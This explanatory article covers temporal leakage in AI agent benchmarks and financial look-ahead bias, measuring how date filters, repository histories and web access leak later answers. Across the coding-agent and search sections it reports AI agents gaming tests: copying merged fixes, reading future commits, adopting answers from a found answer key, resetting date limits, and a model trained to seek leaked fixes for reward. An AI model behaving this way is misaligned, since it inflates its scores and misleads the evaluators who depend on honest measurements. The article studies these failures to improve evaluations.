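# Temporal leakage in evaluations of AI agents, and what financial backtesting can teach about it

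## What temporal leakage is and how a backtest works

Temporal leakage is a fault in tests that use past events. Each test sets an earlier date, called the as-of date, and the system should use only what people could have known by then. If information published later reaches the system during the test, its score rises without any improvement in its ability. AI agents are especially exposed because many of their test tasks come from the past, such as repairing a software bug that programmers have since fixed or answering a question about an election whose winner is now on record. Finance researchers have long struggled with the same fault in tests of trading strategies, and they call it look-ahead bias.

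### Agents, harnesses and past tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search, a command line or a file editor. The model uses the result of each call to choose its next step. Software called the harness runs the agent and controls which tools, files and network addresses it can reach. The harness also records every step, tool call and tool result in a transcript.

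Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. This matters for leakage because the same model's score can be sound if the harness blocks network access but inflated if the harness allows it.

Evaluators like past tasks because the answers already exist, so they can score an agent's work immediately. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, the agent gets a bug report from a popular Python project, and the evaluator runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. Programmers have already fixed the bug, so the evaluator knows which tests a correct repair must pass.

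The incentive to test on past events is even stronger in forecasting. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the predictions as the answers come in. But the wait can last months or years, and developers want to compare a new model with the previous one now. So evaluators use questions that have already resolved and try to limit the agent to information available before the answers were known.

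An ordinary search tool can return material from any date up to today. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats this upper date as a hidden setting, which equals the current date unless somebody changes it. The evaluator has to move it back. In the paper's experiments, the agents tended to reset the date, and the researchers had to add an instruction forbidding it.

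### The backtest and look-ahead bias

A backtest is a test of a strategy or forecaster on past events whose outcomes are known. The word comes from finance. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a historical simulation of an algorithmic investment strategy. The researcher runs the strategy's rules over old prices and computes the profits and losses it would have made. The result is meaningful only if each simulated decision used only information available at the time. The error of using later data is called look-ahead bias.

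Temporal leakage is easy to introduce by accident. Suppose a rule says to buy a share whenever it closes above its average closing price of the past 20 days. On Tuesday the share opens at $100 and closes at $104, and its average is $101. The researcher's data has one row per day, with the opening and closing prices side by side, so a careless simulation may use Tuesday's closing price to trigger a purchase at Tuesday's opening price. It then shows a gain of 4% by the end of the day. Although the prices are correct, no trader could have made that gain, because the closing price was not yet known when the market opened. A sound simulation would instead buy at Wednesday's opening price, say $104.50, and would not record the 4% gain.

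A milder form of the mistake is to buy at Tuesday's close, a price that is final only when trading has stopped. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) avoids both forms by filling its simulated trader's orders at the next opening price.

Published research contains the same error. Rice Business' *When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price* describes how Jefferson Duarte of Rice University and four co-authors re-examined three papers on options trading. One influential study had claimed average returns of more than 3% a day. Its strategy chose contracts at the start of the day with a filter based on each contract's average price over that whole day. When Duarte's team used only what a trader could have known in the morning, the returns were much smaller and the risk was higher. The error was also hard for outsiders to find. For one study, the team had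 to try 190 procedures to work out how the sample was produced.

### A formal definition

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, give a definition that suits both trading strategies and agents. Let K(t) be everything publicly known at time t. Public knowledge only grows, so K at an earlier date is always contained in K at a later one. For any claim c, let τ(c) be the earliest time at which c belongs to K(t) or follows from it. Then:

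c leaks if τ(c) > the as-of date.

In one of their tests, the as-of date is 1 December 2019, and the model has to rank five large American companies from one sector by their share returns over the next six months. China alerted the World Health Organization to the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019, so any mention of the pandemic in the model's reasoning is leakage. Mentioning a company's 2018 debts is not leakage, because those figures had been published before the as-of date.

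The words "or follows from it" in the definition mean that a claim inferred from information available at the time is not a leak. For example, anyone who knew in 2019 that Queen Elizabeth II was born in April 1926 could work out when she would turn 100, so stating that date is not a leak. Truths of arithmetic have no earliest date, and Zhang and colleagues set τ to minus infinity for them.

Whether a fact leaks depends on when it became knowable, which can be well after the period it describes. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, distinguishes a datum's availability from its reference time. If a company publishes its October-to-December profit on 10 February, using that figure in a test with an as-of date of 15 January is leakage, even though the figure describes the past. A filter that checks only which period a number refers to would miss this leak, so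 finance relies on point-in-time data, which is stored with the date each value became known.

Fonseca also states the condition in terms of influence. A system is free of look-ahead if changing any data that became available after time t would never change a decision the system makes at t. This standard differs from the one based on claims, because a leaked fact can appear in an agent's reasoning without affecting its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight each claim by how much it moves the prediction. An evaluator should worry about any leak that reaches the agent, even though a leak affects the score only if it changes an answer.

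### Three routes for later information

Later information can come in through the agent's tools, through the model's memory, or through the evaluator's choice of questions.

Tools are the most obvious route for leakage. A web search can return a page written or updated after the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited two search-engine date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* and found that they do not reliably prevent this. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, report cases of coding agents looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

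Language models can leak future information through memory, which older backtests did not have. Developers train a language model on text up to a training cutoff, and if the cutoff falls after the as-of date, the model's weights may already encode the outcome. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2024, which may encode how share prices moved between 2018 and 2020. Inspecting the data fed to the model during the test will not reveal this leakage, because the leaked information is not in that data. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found that almost none of the papers whose test period might overlap the training data controlled for this leakage.

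The choice of questions can reveal the answers even to a system with no tools and no memory of the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", a question asked in 2021 and used for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025, and that the evaluator already has the answer, can deduce that it is no.

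Zhang and colleagues separated leakage through search from leakage through memory. They used 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Without search, leaked claims carried at most 0.6% of the weight in the models' reasoning, and these were invented claims with late dates. With date-filtered search, the share rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. On 1,942 older questions, which the models could have seen in training, the share without search was 1.0% to 5.2%. On these figures, search looks like a much larger source of leakage than memory. However, the method covers only the reasoning that a model writes out, so it misses remembered outcomes that shape a forecast without appearing in the text, and the figures for memory are probably too low. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) likewise measures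 memorised outcomes and late evidence separately, on the same claims, for automated fact-checking.

Temporal leakage involves information that became known only after a certain date, whether or not anyone had written a test about it. People often confuse it with a better-known problem, the presence of test answers in training data. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answer key can recite the answers. This problem doesn't depend on dates, since an answer key to a set of algebra problems spoils the test even though algebra never changes.

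Some cases belong to both. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) describes agents with web access that can find a benchmark's questions and answers while taking it, for example on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This is also temporal leakage if the task has an as-of date and somebody uploaded the answers after it. The remedies also differ, because cutting off the network stops an agent from looking up an answer key but not from using one that the model has memorised.

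### How much a leak adds to a score

For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the score is usually the share solved. Forecasts need a finer measure, and the most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of two events, and only the first happens. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.34. That is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

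Leaks have a large effect by that measure. In a test by El Lahib and colleagues on 93 questions, a model that read only leak-free pages scored 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%. The same model scored 0.108 when it read pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away. The researchers had picked questions for which at least one retrieved page revealed the answer, so the gap shows the effect of a leak when one is present. The effect on the score for a full benchmark would be smaller.

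How much less depends on how often the agent finds a leak. Say it would solve a share p of the tasks unaided, and that it finds a working leaked answer on a share L of them. It fails 1 − p of the tasks on its own, and the leaks rescue a share L of those failures. Its score is therefore

p + L(1 − p).

With p = 0.60 and L = 0.10, this comes to 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.64. Although a tenth of the tasks leaked, the score rose by only four points because the agent would have solved most of them anyway.

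Leakage raises the scores of weak agents more than those of strong ones, which narrows the gap between them. At the same L of 0.10, an agent with a true rate of 0.30 scores 0.37, while one with a true rate of 0.90 scores 0.91. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. An agent that would solve 62% of tasks unaided and finds leaks on 2% of them scores just under 0.63, so it ranks below the 60% agent, which scores 0.64.

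The formula also shows that marking every leaked success as a failure overcorrects. In the first example, this gives a success rate of 0.54, which is too low because the agent could have solved some of the leaked tasks by itself. Dropping the leaked tasks from the count gives 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60, the true rate. The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If a leak reveals the answer outright and the forecaster trusts it completely, a Brier score of B falls to B(1 − L).

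These estimates assume that leaks are equally common among tasks the agent would have solved and tasks it would have failed. In the first example, the score would stay at 0.60 if every leak fell on a task the agent would have solved anyway, and would rise to 0.70 if every leak fell on a task it would have failed. Leaks could be more common on hard tasks, because an agent that is stuck may search for longer and find more of them. They could also be more common on easy tasks, because well-known bugs and events may be easier and have more written about them afterwards. Rerunning the same tasks with the leak closed would show which effect is larger on a given benchmark.

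## How web search returns information from after the as-of date

Most evaluators rely on the search engine's date filter to keep later information out of a backtest with web search. On Google, adding "before:2021-11-18" to a query should limit the results to pages from before 18 November 2021. Researchers have used such filters, or the publication dates that pages report, in tests of forecasting, fact-checking and news timelines. But a page that passes the filter can still contain later information, because the filter checks only the page's date.

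### One date for a page that keeps changing

A search engine attaches a single date to each web address. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this date as a guess based on some combination of when the page first appeared, when the engine first indexed it and which dates occur in its text. The date may differ from the day someone wrote the sentence that answers the question.

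The researchers give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for Apple shares. The page keeps the same address and indexed date as new prices are added, so it passes a date filter even though it shows later prices. In one test, the researchers asked an agent for the highest price Apple shares would reach on 23 January 2026. With unrestricted web access, the agent gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three runs. When the researchers screened later material out of its tools, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

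Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, write the problem as a formula. Let t be the as-of date and T the later date on which the evaluator runs the search. Let S(Q, W) be the results of queries Q on the web W. The evaluator wants S(Q, Wₜ), the results from the web as it stood at t. With a date filter, the evaluator instead gets

{d in S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t},

which are the results from today's web that carry an early enough date. This set can be wrong in two ways. It omits pages that existed at t but have no date, and it includes pages whose text somebody replaced after t, such as a match preview that a sports site later rewrote as a report of the result. The first error deprives the agent of legitimate evidence and the second gives it the answer. Both are common. Of the documents that the researchers collected from four commercial search services, only 36.8% had a publication date.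 Among those, 6.7% had a date later than the day of retrieval, usually because the site had dated the page by an upcoming event.

### How later facts get past the filter

Websites often update a page without changing its address or date. El Lahib and colleagues studied a question that asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, with an as-of date of 11 November 2021. The date filter returned a database of missile launches that first went online in 2017. Its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023, so the page contained the answer.

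Deleting updated pages from the search results can still leave an agent's score too high. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its update. A forecaster at the time would have read that misleading version, but an agent in the backtest reads neither version.

Later information can also appear beside an old article. For the same missile question, the filter returned a 2016 article with nothing later in its main text. But the website had added a list of related articles, and one entry described a North Korean launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can leak later information in the same way.

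Some timestamps are wrong. For the question "Will an additional state join NATO before 2024?", the search returned a page that was supposedly last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. An evaluator who checked the date printed on the page would also miss this leak. Dates in databases of academic papers can be wrong too. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of agents on recent biomedical studies, found that literature search tools may return 1 January as the date when they lack the month and day. A paper published in November 2026 could then pass a filter set to March 2026. The benchmark's search tools therefore check every returned date again and remove links to later papers that cite the one found. None of the 8,071 records they returned had a date after the as-of date.

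A page can even leak the answer by leaving something out. On 7 October 2021, forecasters began answering the question "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?" The filtered search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it. A model can infer from this that the answer is no, although that isn't written anywhere on the page.

The hardest case to detect is ranking leakage, in which later events affect which old pages a search engine puts first. Google uses its current ranking system even when a search is limited to pages from 2018. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, an article on how the Electoral College, which formally elects the US president, works appeared near the top. That article became an obvious match for the date only after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search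 for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, although it is only one institution in a very large city. The institute later became central to arguments about the origin of COVID-19.

In such a case, the agent gets a hint about which details will turn out to matter, even if every page is old and unaltered. A filter that checks the pages for later facts will find none. This is not leakage under the claim-based definition, since each claim was public on the as-of date, but it is look-ahead under Fonseca's stricter standard, because later data can change the agent's decision. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word frequencies or with an older language model, though they expect worse search results. They present their examples as strong hints rather than proof. A firm test would need a record of how the engine ranked the same pages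 at the time.

### How often a date filter fails

El Lahib and colleagues measured the failure rate on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers set the as-of date to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, 38,879 in all. The search engine DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the questions, for a total of 34,454 pages.

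They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read each page alongside the question and its known answer, and score from 0 to 4 how much the page's later information would help a forecaster. A page scores 0 if it has no later information, or only something irrelevant such as a 2024 copyright notice. A page that hints at the answer only by what it leaves out can score at most 3. The table shows what the other scores mean, using the researchers' example of a question asked in January 2021 about whether countries X and Y will ratify treaty Z by 2024. The percentages are the shares of questions for which at least one page reached the score.

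| Score | Meaning | Example of later information | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | Weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | Major hint | X's parliament took up a ratification bill in 2023 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | The official registry shows that X ratified and Y is not eligible | 41.0% | 54.8% |

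Two people scored 134 pages to check the model. Their scores matched the model's on 76% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Of the 23 pages the model scored 4, the human scorers agreed on 18 and gave the other five a 3. The 41% may therefore be somewhat too high, since a single page out of a hundred is enough to put a question in the bottom row. The 71% is less affected, because a page scored either 3 or 4 counts towards it. Both figures could also be too low, because the model read only selected passages of long pages and could have missed leaks elsewhere in them.

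Counted by page, the rates are much lower: 33.2% of the Google pages and 34.5% of the DuckDuckGo pages contained any later information. The rates by question are higher because each question brings up so many pages. Even a very low rate per page can add up. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, screens search results before the agent sees them. In a random sample of 10,000 screened results, 137 still contained a later fact, a rate of 1.37%. If such leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 results would meet at least one with probability

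1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, in which case fewer than half of the questions would be affected. Still, a leak rate of 1 or 2% per result doesn't mean that only 1 or 2% of the questions were affected.

Leakage was also worse for older questions. For as-of dates in 2021 and 2022, between 46% and 48% of the pages on either engine contained later information. The share was 34.5% on Google and 31.4% on DuckDuckGo for 2023, and 26.6% and 27.7% for 2025. The set had no questions from 2024. The researchers attribute the pattern to websites having had more time to update the older pages. If so, a fixed set of questions leaks more each year it stays in use, and a model tested in 2027 could outscore an equally good model tested in 2025. The overall averages also understate leakage for old questions, since more than half of the Google pages belonged to questions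 from 2025.

### What the leaks do to forecasts

In their test on 93 yes-or-no questions, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages from the Google search. All the questions opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with an average of 73.5 clean pages per question. It was 0.108 with only the pages that scored 3 or 4, of which there were fewer than five per question.

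The clean pages hardly helped, so an evaluator who compared forecasts with and without search could have mistaken the effect of leaks for skill at research. Pages that scored 4 gave a slightly worse result alone (0.129) than together with pages that scored 3. The researchers think the extra pages provided corroboration and kept the model from giving too much weight to one misleading passage.

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 overstates the average inflation on a benchmark, because Google returned a page that gave away the answer for all 93 of these questions but for only 41% of the full set. If 41% of a benchmark's questions improved by the same 0.134 and the rest gained nothing, the score would fall by about 0.055, from 0.242 to 0.187. This estimate is rough. The effect could be larger, because weaker leaks would help with some of the remaining questions. It could also be smaller, because a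 real agent would find the leaking pages among dozens of clean ones, which the experiment did not test.

Another weakness is that the same model scored the pages and made the forecasts. It saw the right answer when it scored the pages. If it misread a page as confirming that answer, it might misread the page the same way when forecasting and reach the right forecast by mistake. The measured effect could then be larger than it would be for a different forecaster.

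Tao and colleagues recorded search results for questions on two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, while the outcomes were still open. After the markets settled, they sampled 60 of the questions in proportion to the number on each subject, without regard to whether their results leaked. They then sent the same queries to the same search services again, with and without each service's date filter. A language model that was given the outcome judged which results contained later information. In the table, "revealed" means that the leaking results came close to stating the outcome.

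| Search service | Questions revealed, no date filter | Questions revealed, date filter on | Brier score, date filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable filter | – |

For comparison, Tavily search results recorded before the outcome occurred were judged to reveal it for 10% of the questions. In most of those cases, the facts were already public at the time or the judging model raised a false alarm, so a few percentage points of the figures in the table are probably noise too.

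The filters failed for different reasons. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the as-of date, but 61% of Exa's results had no date and passed through. Serper supplies Google's rankings, and 12% of its results still had dates after the as-of date. Tavily provides no dates, so nobody outside the company can check its filter. Most of the leaked items were final scores, company earnings and lists of software changes.

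The forecasts in this test came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 0.224 on the results recorded live. Its scores with Exa and Tavily were significantly better than that, while the difference for Serper could be chance. The 0.080 with Exa must come mainly from leaks, because Gemini scored about the same with Exa (0.213) as with Tavily (0.218) on evidence recorded live for the full set of questions. No model matched the market prices on live evidence, where the prices scored 0.176 on the full set. Gemini easily beat that score when it used Exa on questions that had already been settled, so it had probably seen the answers.

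These scores estimate average inflation better than those from the 93 selected questions, but only for similar questions. All 60 were due to close within two weeks of selection, and 44 concerned sport or culture, where many websites report a result at once. The leaks appeared within weeks of the events, so a recent as-of date gives little protection.

Chai and colleagues had five models answer 61 past questions twice, first with unrestricted web search and then with another language model removing results that were dated after the as-of date or gave away the answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored between 48 and 69 with unrestricted search and between 23 and 35 with screening, and each model lost 25 to 37 points. Some of that loss may come from missing evidence, because in a labelled sample about a quarter of the full pages that the screen blocked were safe. Even with unrestricted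 search, no model came close to 100. Some pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, some searches missed useful pages, and agents sometimes misread or distrusted what they found.

### Agents that find the benchmark's own answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, measured how often agents come across a benchmark's answer key. They ran three Perplexity search agents on three exam-style benchmarks and checked whether the retrieved pages included copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face.

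The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. In one case an agent worked out a wrong answer, then found the answer key and replaced its answer with the one in the key. Other users had made the copies by reposting the questions without the access controls on the official versions.

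The affected questions might have been easier than the rest, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the full score on Humanity's Last Exam.

That estimate covers only one website. The researchers also tried limiting search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA but hardly changed on GPQA, where search had made little difference. The drop could mean later pages on other sites had been raising scores. But Perplexity's date filter depends on information supplied with each page and may fail when that information is missing, so it could have excluded some earlier pages and kept some later ones.

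*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the content of retrieved pages instead of looking for one site's addresses, and found far more exposure. It used six sets of medical questions, many of which exam-preparation sites and forums have copied. The answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, were retrievable from the web. When the main test agent, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved the answer to one of these questions, it answered correctly 97.5% of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

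Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by no more than 4%. The formula p + L(1 − p) helps explain why leaks can be common but have little effect. Tongyi Deep Research answered 89% of the MedQA questions correctly without search, so even if it had found every answer online, its score could have risen by at most 11 points.

### A date limit that barely changed scores

One experiment seems to show that later information hardly matters. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 research tasks built from academic papers. In each task, an agent receives a question based on a paper's abstract, searches for literature and writes a report. It gets a retrieval score for finding the right papers and a reasoning score based on checking the report against true-or-false statements about the original paper. To test whether papers published after the original distort these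 scores, the researchers gave OpenAI's research agent a limit on publication dates. Retrieval accuracy went from 25.18% to 25.27% and reasoning accuracy from 59.94% to 59.41%, and the researchers concluded that later papers had a negligible effect.

The limit was only an instruction in the agent's prompt, so the search tool could still return later papers. The researchers do not report whether the agent obeyed. If it kept reading later papers, the two conditions were nearly the same, and similar scores would be expected.

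The test was probably also small, since its scores without the limit are identical to those Guo and colleagues report elsewhere for a subset of 20 tasks. The averages also combine larger changes in opposite directions. With the limit, reasoning accuracy fell from 62.69% to 58.59% on tasks based on research papers and rose from 57.19% to 60.22% on tasks based on review articles. With so few tasks, changes of that size could be due to chance.

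Even a strictly enforced date limit might have had little effect here, because the tasks are not about future events. In the tasks based on research papers, the only correct result is the original paper, which the limit still allows. The agent found it half the time, with or without the limit. In a forecasting test, by contrast, the outcome becomes public only after the as-of date, so a working limit would remove every page that reports it.

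## How coding agents find fixes made after the task

A coding agent can find later information without a search engine. Most coding benchmarks give the agent a software project as it stood just before programmers fixed a bug, and that moment is the as-of date. The real project now includes the fix, which the agent may find in its own copy of the project or be able to download.

### How a fixed bug becomes a test

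Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which holds the current files and a history of saved changes, called commits. A user who finds a bug describes it in an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the maintainers may merge into the project. Many projects do this in public on GitHub, a website that hosts code.

SWE-bench pairs issues with the pull requests that resolved them. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, and the builders kept only merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests. The agent starts from the repository as it was before the merge and is not supposed to see the tests that came with the fix.

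Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way but with longer tasks. It selected pairs of consecutive commits that fixed a bug or added a feature and that made new tests go from failing to passing. People then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

With either method, somebody published a working answer to every public task after its as-of date.

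### Where the fix survives

The nearest copy of the fix is often in the repository's history. To set up a task, the evaluator returns the files to their state before the fix, but this doesn't delete the later commits. An agent that browses the history for clues can come across the commit that fixed the bug and read the repair.

Even if the evaluator cleans the history, the project's public page still shows the merged pull request and the corrected files. Package registries, from which programmers install libraries, also carry the fix in every version released after it. An agent allowed to install software can therefore download a newer copy of the library it is supposed to repair. CAISI, the US government centre for which Hamin and Edelman wrote, saw OpenAI's o3 model use both methods.

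An environment built after a bug was fixed can reveal to an agent that a fix exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine, but the machine had been set up after the fix, so jq worked correctly. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, and it went looking for the fix.

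### The leak in SWE-bench and its successor

In 2025 a user reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could read future commits during a test. The maintainers had tried to hide these commits and believed they had succeeded. After the report, they removed them from the benchmark's images, the packaged environments in which agents work, and they cleaned the images further in early 2026. Evaluators who had already downloaded the old images still had the leak.

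A model can also learn during training to look for leaked fixes. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on unpatched images and rewarded it whenever its repair passed the tests. The model tended to earn the reward by looking at future commits. Xiaomi switched to the corrected images for its own evaluation.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault, which users reported in 2025 and again in 2026. Between those reports, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also adopted it and found agents taking fixes from both the stored history and the network. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its staff closed both routes in their own copy, and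 warns that the routes may still be open in the official images in the testing framework they used. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four coding benchmarks the company used were vulnerable to some degree.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the history leak alone adds to scores. They ran agents on SWE-Bench Pro in the public images and again in copies that had the same files but no later commits. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, which took it from above to below the 53.4% that its developer, Anthropic, had published. Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32, while other models hardly changed. When the researchers explicitly told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the leak added 17 points to one model's score and 21 to the other's.

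Opus 4.6 lost more points than the recorded lookups can explain. The agent opened the commit with the original fix on only 4.67% of tasks, so those lookups could have added at most 4.67 points to its score. The count covers only one way of displaying a commit, and the agent may have read fixes in other ways. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

### Cursor's study

In 2026, Jain and his colleagues at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, studied repository history and the web together. They built an AI auditor to judge whether an agent had worked out a repair or retrieved the known one, and gave it 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, working on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor read each problem statement and transcript without knowing whether the repair had passed.

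In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the stored history, which still contained commits made after the task in the old images that Cursor was using. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

In a few cases, agents found the hidden tests. One came across a copy of SWE-bench online that showed them along with the reference solution. Another wrote the exact error message the tests checked for into its code.

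Cursor then built a sealed harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the stored history with a single commit containing the current files. It restores the original history only for scoring. The harness also blocks the network, except for listed package registries, so the agent can install the software it needs. Jain calls this a best-effort control. If a listed registry offers newer versions of the project under repair, the agent might still be able to download the fix.

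On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% in the standard harness to 73.0% in the sealed one. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Cursor has an interest in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark, but a company trying to make its product look good would be unlikely to choose this result.

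Cursor tested more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table shows each model's result at the highest reasoning setting tested.

| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
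| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The leak changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than both GPT models and Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but came last in the sealed one. The leak also exaggerated progress. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points but the sealed score rose by only 6.0, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared when the agents could no longer look up fixes.

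The difference tended to be larger at higher reasoning settings. For Opus 4.8, it was between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings, 8.2 at the next and 9.1 at the highest. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 1.1 to 2.6 to 3.4. An agent that works longer has more opportunities to search, but the changes from one setting to the next are small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

The prompt also affects leakage. Jain notes that lookups became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Differences in prompting may also explain why Gupta and colleagues found a loss of almost seven points for Opus 4.6 from the history alone, while Cursor found a loss of less than one point from the history and the web combined. The harness that Gupta and colleagues used encourages Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, which may have led Opus 4.6 to explore the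 history more thoroughly. Evaluators therefore can't correct a model's score by subtracting a fixed amount for leakage.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on programming the rules of computer games, found an effect in the same direction. It ran five combinations of model and harness on tasks taken from existing repositories, with the network open and with it sealed. Four combinations retrieved the original source code, and all four solved more tasks with the network open.

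### Why the score fell by only 14 points

Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, but it could solve most of those tasks by itself. It still scored 73.0% in the sealed harness, whereas counting all those successes as failures would leave about 32%.

The formula for inflation, p + L(1 − p), accounts for the numbers well. Cursor doesn't make this calculation, but its results supply both inputs. The sealed score gives p = 0.73, the share of tasks the agent solves unaided. The web lookups give L = 0.57, the share on which it finds a leaked answer. The predicted score with the leak is

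0.73 + 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.88,

or 88%, close to the 87.1% that Cursor observed. Using the 63% for L would be a mistake, because it is a share of successes and L is a share of all tasks. As a share of all tasks, the successes with a retrieved fix come to 0.63 × 87.1%, or about 55%, which gives almost the same prediction.

Opus 4.8's score fell by 14.1 points, about a quarter of the 55% of tasks that it had passed with a retrieved fix. It could therefore solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided, which is close to its rate on the whole benchmark. This suggests that it found fixes about as often for tasks it could solve unaided as for tasks it couldn't.

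Turning the formula around shows why Composer 2.5 lost more. The share of leaked answers needed to produce a given score is

L = (score with the leak − p) / (1 − p).

This comes to 0.52 for Opus 4.8 and 0.45 for Composer 2.5. Composer may have looked up fixes somewhat less often than Opus and still gained more, because it would have failed more of those tasks without help. The size of a model's drop is therefore a poor measure of how often it looks up fixes.

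These estimates treat the sealed score as the agent's true ability, but it may slightly understate that ability because blocking the network also removes documentation and other material that was available before the fix. The 57% and 63% also depend on the auditor's judgement, and Jain reports no comparison with human reviewers.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

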